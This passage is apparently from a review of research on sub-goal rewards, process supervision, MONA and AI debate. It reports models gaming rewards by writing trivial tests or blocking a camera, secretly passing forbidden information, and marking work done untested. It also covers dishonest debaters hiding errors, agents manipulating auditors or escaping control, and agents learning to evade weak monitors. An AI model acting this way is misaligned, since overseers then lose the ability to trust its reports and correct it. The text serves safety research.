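Attempt B is 0.12 above average at collecting and 0.12 below average at interpreting. Training therefore encourages the agent's actions around the turn that decided the outcome of the collecting, and discourages those around the turn where it misread the result. The shares always add up to the reward from the environment, so a model that grades itself can move credit around but can't increase the total, even though it has an incentive to be generous.

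The method beat the baseline by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and by 9.8 on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with holes. On two search tasks, HotpotQA and DeepResearch, the differences were within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how often an attempt did well on one sub-task and badly on another, which was common in ScienceWorld and rare in the search tasks.

Some of the 11.5 points may not come from the sub-tasks, because the full method also lets the agent reflect on its failures and retry. The confidence interval of 9.8 to 13.3 accounts only for the choice of test tasks, so the result of another training run could fall outside it. The lists also took a lot of human effort, since each environment's list needed several rounds of revision.

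### Sub-tasks from a language model

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 choose the sub-goals. Their system, RDA, splits an instruction for a simulated robot into sub-tasks and writes several versions of a reward function, each with a component for every sub-task. It trains a policy on each version. GPT-5 then looks at recordings of the results, scores each sub-task from 0 to 1, and revises the sub-tasks and the reward code. RDA runs this cycle five times.

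In one task, a humanoid robot had to push a box to a target with its hands. An early version leaned its torso on the box and pushed it to the target that way. One sub-task required the robot to place both hands on the box. GPT-5 scored this sub-task at 0.5 and reworded it to require that both hands stay in contact. It also changed the code to multiply the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact readings, so a robot pushing with its torso alone earned nothing for progress.

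Lee and colleagues mainly compared their method with Eureka, an earlier one in which a language model also writes reward code but revises it using only numerical scores. They had another model, GPT-4.1, watch videos of the behaviour and rate how well it matched the instruction.

| Source of the rewards | 12 tabletop tasks: match / success | 4 humanoid tasks: match / success |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark designers | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.08 |
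| Eureka | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.47 / slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.42 |

Judging the designers by their poor match on the humanoid tasks is partly unfair, because Lee and colleagues wrote those instructions themselves when the benchmark's rewards already existed. GPT-5 also worked from an outline written by a person. The box instruction told the robot to walk to the box, stand behind it, keep contact and push, and GPT-5 expanded this into seven sub-tasks.

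Lee and colleagues also added the parts of RDA to Eureka one at a time, on two of the tasks. Looking at the recordings raised the match from 0.35 to 0.82 and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding sub-tasks then raised success to 1.0, but the match only to 0.84. So on these tasks, the sub-tasks helped the robots learn, but almost all of the improvement in behaviour came from checking what the robots did.

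Sub-tasks from a model can also interfere with each other. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball consistently discouraged the robot from trying to throw it.

### Sub-goals that suit the solver

RDA rewrites its sub-tasks, but a system can also train the part that produces the sub-goals. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) measures how that training affects the sub-goals. Each task is to write a short program that turns one list of numbers into another. A network called the decomposer predicts what the list should look like after the next step, and a second network, the solver, writes the instruction for that step.

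For example, a program turns [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4] by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The right first sub-goal is [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. The usual training teaches the decomposer to copy reference sub-goals from a known correct program. A decomposer trained this way predicted [7, 0, 2, 3, −1], which has three of the five numbers right. But no single instruction can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to become different numbers.

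Zenkner and colleagues kept the copying and added a reward based on the solver, which stayed fixed. The reward is higher the more probability the solver gives to the correct instruction after seeing the sub-goal. At each training step the decomposer samples a sub-goal *O*ˢ, and the method compares its reward with that of the decomposer's current best guess *O*ᵍ:

$$A = R(O^s) - R(O^g)$$

If *A* is positive, the sampled sub-goal becomes more likely, and if *A* is negative, less likely. These are the results on Deepcoder, one of their two sets of list problems:

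| | Copying only | Copying plus solver reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals identical to the reference | 79.2% | 31.7% |
| Steps where the solver wrote the reference instruction | 73.0% | 87.2% |
| Whole tasks solved | 66.5% | 73.6% |

On the Lambdabeam tasks, the share solved rose from 58.5% to 64.9%. On a third set, made up of text problems whose parts have to come in a fixed order, both decomposers solved 94.1%. This suggests the gains on the other sets come from choosing between different ways to split a task.

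The first two rows of the table show that the solver received the reference sub-goal in only 31.7% of steps but wrote the reference instruction in 87.2%. The reference instruction always produces the reference sub-goal, so in at least 55% of steps the solver wrote the right instruction but did not reach the sub-goal it had been given. The system never compares the given sub-goal with the instruction's result, so a sub-goal can work as a hint that prompts the solver to write the right instruction. A run-time check that each sub-goal had been reached would have rejected most of these steps, even though they were correct.

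Ought predicted, without running an experiment, that training on the final result would cause this kind of drift in what the parts mean. The drift is much greater when the decomposer is trained on the solver reward alone and no longer learns to copy the reference sub-goals. Only 2–9% of its sub-goals then matched the reference during training. The solver could still write the right instruction for more than half of the training steps, but the system solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks in a single training run.

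Sensible-looking sub-goals can still be useful. When Zenkner and colleagues gave the same solver the exact reference sub-goals, it solved 94.7% of the Deepcoder tasks, far more than with either decomposer. The problem was imperfect copying of those sub-goals. However, out of 2,000 tasks, the solver completed an average of 63 with the trained decomposer that it failed with the exact sub-goals, nearly always using a different program.

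The reference sub-goals also came from computer-generated programs, so the experiment doesn't directly test what seems natural to people. It does show that a sub-goal's resemblance to a correct plan is a poor guide to whether a particular solver can use it. For instance, a person's tidy plan full of long subtractions may be wrong for a solver that has trouble with them.

Part of the gain may come from how Zenkner and colleagues trained the solver. They trained it to write the next instruction from the input and the final output, and gave it a sub-goal in place of the final output only when the system ran. ExeDec, an older system, trains its solver on the reference sub-goals. The new method's lead over ExeDec was statistically significant on longer Deepcoder programs and on Lambdabeam, but not on Deepcoder tasks like those in training.

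A test with the language model Llama-3.1-8B gave a result in the same direction. The model solved 69 of 200 tasks after extra training with the solver reward, and 61 after the same amount of extra copying. On 18 tasks only one version succeeded, the solver-reward version on 13 and the copying version on 5. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

### Training the planner and the agent together

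Zenkner and colleagues kept their solver fixed, but Mondal and Wang (2026), in *JHiMA-WebRL*, trained two models together, a planner and an actor, on tasks such as cancelling an order on a shopping site. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote down the sub-goals behind each of a set of recordings of people and agents using computers, giving about 76,000 examples. The planner learned from these to turn the instruction and the first screenshot into a list of sub-goals. The actor learned to click and type given that list.

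In the joint training, the planner writes three lists for each task and the actor makes seven attempts with each. A list's score is the share of its attempts that succeed. Suppose the lists lead to five, two and two successes, for scores of 0.71, 0.29 and 0.29. Training compares each score with the average, 0.43, and makes the first list more likely (+0.29) and the others less likely (−0.14 each). The actor learns by comparing attempts that used the same list, so it gets no credit for receiving a good one.

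| Version | Success on 154 web tasks |
|---|---|
| Planner and actor trained together | 37.2% |
| Only the actor trained further, planner fixed | 33.4% |
| Neither trained further | 35.1% |
| Actor with no planner, trained further | 34.9% or 35.2% |

Joint training beat training the actor alone by 3.8 points, or about six tasks. Mondal and Wang warn that variation between runs matters for differences this small. They also report a 13.2-point lead over a 32-billion-parameter agent that they trained on the same tasks. Sub-goals explain little of this lead, because their 7-billion-parameter actor with no planner was already 11.2 points ahead of that agent.

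To test whether the sub-goals were real milestones, Mondal and Wang had GPT-5.2-Codex judge which ones each attempt had completed. When one successful and one failed attempt were paired at random, the successful one had completed a larger share of its sub-goals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was the same before the joint training, so the sub-goals still tracked success after the planner adapted. However, a complete list includes the task's last step, so an attempt that completes every item has more or less succeeded by definition. A harder test would use only the early sub-goals to predict the outcome.

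The planner also writes its list once and can't revise it. In one map task, the agent kept switching between the zoom controls until it had used up its 15 steps.

### Sub-behaviours that turn into copies

All of these systems started with ready-made sub-goals from people, language models or known correct programs. An agent can also try to use the end reward alone to learn both its sub-behaviours, called options, and a rule for choosing between them. The usual failure is option collapse, in which the options become nearly identical.

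The cause is easiest to see in the probability of an action. Suppose the agent in state *s* picks option *o* with probability *μ*(*o*|*s*), and that option picks action *a* with probability *π*ₒ(*a*|*s*). Overall, the agent picks *a* with probability

$$\sum_o \mu(o \mid s)\, \pi_o(a \mid s)$$

The end reward depends only on the agent's actions, not on which option chose them. If a courier has three options and each learns the whole delivery, the courier acts as it would with one good policy and earns the same reward. Nothing in the reward makes the options differ, and training tends to make them more alike, because the best move in a given state is the same whichever option is running. Alternatively, one option gets slightly better early on, so the agent picks it more often and it improves further while the others go unused. In both cases the success rate can look fine, but the agent has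 no parts worth reusing.

One remedy is to reward each option for being recognisable. A separate network predicts from the state which option is running, and the option gets a larger bonus when the prediction is confident and correct. With three equally likely options, the bonus log *q*(*o*|*s*) − log(1/3) is zero if the network can't tell them apart and about 1.1 if it is certain and correct. But recognisable options can still be useless. For example, a courier could get the full bonus by spinning in a different corner for each option.

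Andreas and colleagues' sketches avoided the problem by sharing labelled sub-policies between tasks, but labels don't always prevent it. When Terzolo and colleagues listed general abilities such as "reasoning" and "tool use", the model tended to name the same decisive turn for every one, so the divided reward behaved like a single reward again. They recommend listing stages of the task instead.

### Long-running software agents

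Companies that build software agents face the same choice, but they can act on it without retraining the language model by changing the harness, the software that gives the model instructions, files and tools. The evidence here is weaker because it is mainly developers' reports on their own systems.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with projects too long for one session, where each session starts with no memory of the last. According to a summary of the same name, agents typically failed by trying to build everything at once, declaring a half-built project finished, or marking features as done without testing them.

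Anthropic used a long list of sub-goals with tests. An agent wrote the list of features in the first session, and a coding agent worked through it bit by bit in later sessions. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the list had over 200 features, each with steps for testing it, and every feature was initially marked "passes: false". For a chat program, the steps might be to send a message, delete it, reload the page and check that it has gone. The list lets an agent with no memory of earlier sessions see what is unfinished.

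In March 2026, Anthropic described a version with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. The specification covers what to build but omits most technical details, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. A generator writes the code in "sprints", one feature at a time. An evaluator then uses the running program as a customer would. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agree on a contract that defines "done". The contract for the level editor in a program for making video games had 27 criteria. A sprint fails if the work falls below the threshold on any of the evaluator's grades.

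The evaluator has to be separate because agents tend to praise their own work. Even separate evaluators at first found real faults and then justified approving the work anyway, so the developer spent several rounds rewriting their instructions.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced a game maker with playable games when it used the full harness, but when it worked alone, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness cost over 20 times as much, and Anthropic doesn't report what a single agent could do with that budget. The comparison is also based on only one request and one developer's opinion of the results.

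More telling is what Anthropic removed as its models improved:

| Part of the harness | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting afresh with a cleared memory | Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish as its memory filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Kept the generator coherent over a long build | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluation after every sprint | Caught faults feature by feature | Moved to the end of the build |
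| Planner | Stopped the generator from building too little | Kept |

Without sprints, Opus 4.6 worked coherently on a music program for over two hours. The evaluator still found that the record button didn't record and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. But Anthropic found that the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could do reliably alone.

So the rules about how to divide the work were removed first, and the description of what to build and the independent test lasted longer. Wen and colleagues similarly observed that their automated researchers did worse with a fixed sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says more generally that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date. Newer models may well have made more of this harness unnecessary.

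Anthropic's agents had to write their own feature lists because nothing yet defined a finished game maker. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, his program for running JavaScript, already had much of its success test. A port has to do what the original did, so tests of the original's behaviour still apply when the code underneath changes. With a test like that, a designer can let the agent divide up the work and still check whether the pieces form a working program. But as with other coding tests, a port can pass and still lose something users rely on if no test covers it.

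## Can sub-goals keep an agent's plans within what people can check?

People can follow an agent's plan more easily when each step is short and has a stated purpose. But as long as the agent also earns reward for the final result, it can learn steps whose real purpose nobody has noticed. Some researchers therefore propose training agents only on people's judgments of each step, with no reward for the final result.

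### Removing the incentive

In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought argues that designers can't write a test for whether an action has side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so they reward stand-ins for what they want. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution becomes the easiest way to get a high score, Ought expects a capable enough agent to do it eventually. An agent whose training includes no score for results has no such reason to interfere with how people measure them.

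Ought also wants to limit how much an agent computes between the points where people can read its work. It worries most about an agent working out the equivalent of a new branch of science that people can't follow. Limiting the agent's hidden computation and memory makes this harder.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), Steven Byrnes examines a version without that limit and attributes it to Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The agent may think for five hours with nobody watching, but without internet access or human contact. It then prints one proposed action, such as an email. People audit a random sample of these printouts, score each action on whether it looks like a good idea, and use the scores to train the agent.

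The main rule is that once an agent's action has affected the world, later scores must never be used to train whatever led to that action. Suppose the agent emails a supplier on Monday and proposes another step on Tuesday. Tuesday's score can train the thinking behind Tuesday's proposal but not whatever led to Monday's email. If the email won the agent influence that made Tuesday's audit go better, training would not reinforce sending it.

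Byrnes accepts that this solves a narrow problem, since training no longer strengthens a habit of acquiring money, influence or computing power when that habit succeeds. Training still rewards persuasive printouts. He expects the agent's explanations to become more elaborate, then manipulative, and sometimes false where the auditors can't check. He considers this much less dangerous than rewarding an agent for escaping control.

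However, he thinks most of the danger remains. To do well in audits, an agent has to predict what its auditors will think, and they care about the future. The agent may therefore develop its own preferences about the future. During training, those preferences help it pass the next audit, so even short-sighted training strengthens them. They might conflict with the auditors' wishes only in an unfamiliar situation, such as the agent's first real chance to escape, when it would be too late to correct them. This is a form of the problem that Langosco and colleagues found in their coin game, where an agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

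Byrnes at first understood process supervision as a promise that people would know what an agent was doing because it printed out its steps. He objected that this mixed up "a plan and a hope", namely the plan to train on the printouts and the hope that they describe all the thinking that matters.

### How MONA works

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only the reward for that action. The approval is non-myopic because an overseer, either a person or a system, judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task.

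The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough on its own. Overseers can easily miss it because each step may look harmless.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's choice at each step depends on its reward now and the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent in state *s*ᵢ instead chooses the action *a* that maximises only:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

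Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

The overseer would score each of the courier robot's moves by how much it seems to help deliver the parcel. An overseer who didn't know about the hatch would see no reason for the robot to roll towards that wall, and would score those moves low. The robot would then have no incentive to learn the route through the hatch, whether it was a clever shortcut or a way round a security measure.

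Scoring each step isn't enough by itself to keep an agent's plans within what people can check. If training adds up the rewards across steps, as usual, an early action gets credit for every high score it makes possible later. The agent then learns to take steps that look good and also set up later rewards, including ones it doesn't deserve.

Farquhar and colleagues state as a theorem that an agent trained in the ordinary way can gain by controlling any later state or reward, while a MONA agent can gain only by controlling the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent can still win approval by misleading the overseer about its current step, which is the persuasion problem that Byrnes described.

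They also prove that MONA can do better than copying an expert. Suppose the approval for a move equals the reward the expert would collect from the resulting state. The agent then picks the best move assuming the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that does this at every step gets at least as much reward as the expert. If the approval came from a perfect expert, the agent would be perfect too, but having such an expert would make training the agent unnecessary.

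### An agent that writes its own tests

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, to solve short programming problems in two steps. First, the model wrote ten tests. A separate copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was allowed and its expected answer was right. It did not score coverage, meaning how much of the problem the tests checked. Then the model wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

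The trick is to write tests that are correct but trivial. In these invented figures, which omit the length penalty, the model's program would pass eight out of ten varied tests. The reward for the tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the program, as in the experiment.

| | Ten varied tests | One easy test, ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.8 | 1.0 |
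| Total that shapes test-writing in ordinary training | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Total that shapes test-writing in MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Both methods used exactly the same rewards. They differed only in whether the program's reward could affect how the model learned to write tests.

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was consistently hacking its reward. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] comes back as [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]. Its program returned any list unchanged. That program was eight characters shorter than one that sorts the list, which earned it another 0.016 points. Later in training, the model often wrote programs that returned a fixed answer.

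The model trained with MONA sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, models trained with MONA earned less training reward, but their programs did better on good tests that Farquhar and colleagues had held back. A designer who saw only the training reward would have picked the wrong model.

Signs of trouble appeared before the hacking was obvious. One problem was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. The model in ordinary training tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. Both models' tests included some wrong expected answers.

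MONA didn't reward good coverage either. Ten easy tests could get the same reward as ten varied ones, so any variety had to come from what the model already tended to write. If a model wrote narrow tests to begin with, the training would not have pushed it to improve them. The experiment's starting point was also artificial. Gemini could already solve such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left training something to improve. They think this affected the learning in subtle ways.

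### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a much simpler test, based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves around a small grid containing two boxes, and its designer wants it to push one of them into a hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The run ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. With invented move counts of 8 for the intended solution and 20 for the trick, the agent would earn 0.92 points for the first and 1.80 for the second.

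Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how much reward a policy that behaved as intended would collect from each state onward. With this approval and a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. As they lengthened the horizon to count more of the later rewards, agents increasingly learned to block the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. Agents that looked only one step ahead failed at the task more often, but even with large errors, agents with a somewhat longer horizon did well without hacking. This is only partly reassuring, because the designer has to know how long a horizon is safe. The safe horizon was longer when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a designer who hasn't noticed a trick can't know how many steps it takes.

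In another version, the agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about the time it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA removes the reward for such a trick, so it can correct an agent that already knows the trick as well as keep an agent from stumbling on it.

### Judging before the results are in

A busy overseer might prefer to let the agent carry on, see how the task turns out, and then score the earlier step. This would be more accurate when the results aren't misleading, but it would bring back the incentive that MONA removes, because an overseer who scores an early step by its result will approve of it even if the result is misleadingly good.

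In an experiment on loan decisions, MONA prevented a model from secretly passing on information it was not supposed to use, but the behaviour returned when approval came from playing out each decision and scoring the result. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to decide which of an agent's steps to approve. The safest is to approve a step only if it would help the overseer finish the task themselves. This is very restrictive, because the overseer must be able to carry out the whole plan. The researchers expect it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the step would be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next. People can usually judge a plan they couldn't have produced or carried out.

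The overseer could also ask someone better at predicting, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. But if the traders spotted a trick that would earn the agent a high reward, they could bet on its success without telling anyone why. Simulating the rest of the task is riskier still, although it gives the agent no reason to exploit real-world features that the simulation lacks. The riskiest option is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the overseer runs the whole task for real and scores each step by the final reward.

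### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written a program that recognised the inputs in its own tests and printed the expected answers. Sycophancy is another example, because one flattering reply can earn a high score. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough to judge accurately and too small for the agent to do serious harm. Nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable agent.

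The method also rules out most good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good in advance. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA. Agents trained this way could still become better than people at a task, but mainly through plans that people can see are good beforehand.

Byrnes expects the loss to be much larger. He compares the agent to an employee who believes, each time they press "Send", that the world is about to end and that their boss will then judge that one email, so they don't care whether the project succeeds or even whether anyone else reads the email. Suppose, for example, that an agent designing an aeroplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. This may be the right question, but the auditor would need to know the design and a good deal of metallurgy to prefer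 it to a thousand similar-sounding ones, and the agent has no reason of its own to pick the useful one. The auditor might have to repeat much of the project to judge such steps well.

Byrnes allowed in 2023 that using sub-goals might not hold back the systems of the time, and might even help them, since they weren't very good at working things out for themselves. His forecast also depends on future systems learning much as a human brain does, and he suspected that there were good answers to his complaints that he hadn't found. In one small case, the programming experiment, short-sighted training improved the real results, but the overseer could easily understand all the problems.

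Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge objections from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who argued in 2020 that short-sighted training would make the overseer's job far harder for no clear gain in safety. A designer can train a Go program by recognising a win, but approving single moves would require an understanding of Go as deep as the program's. Likewise, under ordinary training, an overseer who doesn't know whether an email was a good idea can wait for the reply and score that.

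Ngo also showed that a designer can turn any approval score *M* into an ordinary reward:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

A far-sighted agent that maximises its total *R* will choose the same actions as a short-sighted agent that maximises *M* at each step. Ngo concluded that short-sighted training doesn't by itself prevent long-term planning, because an agent that predicts consequences well may earn more approval under either kind of training.

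But the term subtracted in the formula is the best approval available in the next state, so under MONA an agent gains nothing by steering towards states where approval is high. The later terms cancel, as in potential-based reward shaping. Ordinary training uses the same step scores but subtracts nothing, so the agent in the programming experiment could gain by writing easy tests.

Ngo's deeper objection concerns the overseer's predictions. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough, the overseer effectively reads the propaganda, and may be swayed by it and approve the first paragraph. Ngo doubts that a prediction too vague to have this effect could guide demanding work such as building a rocket, where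 the overseer must know months ahead which bolts will be needed.

This would be a serious problem for an overseer who judges every step by imagining all its consequences. But people also judge actions by rules and habits, and a person watching the boat in CoastRunners could disapprove of driving in circles without predicting the final score. An overseer who is more capable than the agent, perhaps because other AI systems are helping, would also be harder to sway. The objection is strongest for the tasks people most want help with, which neither they nor their assistants know how to do.

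For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended that developers start by monitoring agents more closely instead of using MONA, since they thought people could still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Using a weak monitor's verdicts as reward in ordinary training is risky, because the agent may learn to avoid detection. They compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

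### A perfect overseer and a learned one

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already did the right thing, which real designers won't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried replacing that policy with an overseer that had to learn what to approve.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
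| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Only the last row is a new result. The figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, so they confirm the original findings without repeating the experiment.

Heath built the learned overseer from two simple statistical models trained on 512 examples. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

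The agent in the last row did neither of these things in about 88% of its runs. Heath suggests that it was undertrained. This seems likely, because it had 1,536 steps of practice compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover a trick with two boxes, so the 0% is almost no evidence of safety. With more practice, the agent might learn the task, the trick or both.

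The study is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed, and most of its settings had only one training run. Its overseer learned from examples of the hack. MONA is meant to help when nobody knows what the hack looks like, so a stricter test would train the overseer without those examples.

### A false claim made of plausible pieces

MONA assumes that an overseer can judge one step at a time. Even if every judgement is reasonable, the combined result may be false or unsafe. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The debaters split a large claim into smaller ones, then split one of those, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can check.

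Debate follows only one path through the pieces because checking all of them can be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even when an AI system's own calculation is short, a version in steps that a person could judge may be too long for the system to write out.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They improved the rules several times, but found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

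For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number *N* is prime, meaning that only 1 and *N* divide it exactly. In fact, *N* is the product of two different large primes. Both debaters know the claim is false, because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors.

The dishonest debater divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of *N* into a thousand ranges and makes a smaller claim about each one, that it contains no divisor of *N*. If all the claims are true, *N* is prime, so the list is complete in the KAOS sense. Exactly one claim is false. The honest debater knows this, but can't say which one without making progress towards finding the divisor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

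If the honest debater has to pick a claim to challenge, they have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The dishonest debater can then split the range in the chosen claim into smaller ranges, until a claim concerns a single number. The judge can check that claim by division, and the result will almost certainly support the dishonest debater.

The judge can't reject every argument that the honest debater says must contain an error somewhere, because if *N* really were prime, an honest debater could support that with the same thousand claims, and a dishonest opponent could also say that they must contain an error. An overseer who approves steps separately has a similar problem. As far as anyone knows, each of the thousand claims is 99.9% likely to be true, so each deserves approval, even though the conclusion is false.

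### Estimates instead of refutations

In prover-estimator debate, a theoretical reply from 2025, one debater, the prover, splits the main claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, so an honest estimator no longer has to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim.

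In the example, the estimator would give each of the thousand claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't gain by challenging any of these estimates, because it doesn't know where the divisor is either. If the claims are treated as independent, the chance that all thousand are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. That is too low to establish that *N* is prime, so the dishonest prover no longer wins by hiding an error that neither side can find.

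The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. The argument about divisors isn't stable, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise the combined chance from 37% to about 90%. An honest prover can't use it either, and would need a different argument to show that a number really is prime. The protocol protects the judge from certain false arguments, but it may leave true claims unproved when they have no stable argument.

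It also assumes that the estimator has about as much computing power as the prover, and that the human judge is right about the smallest claims. The theory shows that a good estimator with that much computing power exists, but training still has to find it. If the trained estimator were slightly overconfident about each of a thousand steps, the judge could again accept a false conclusion.
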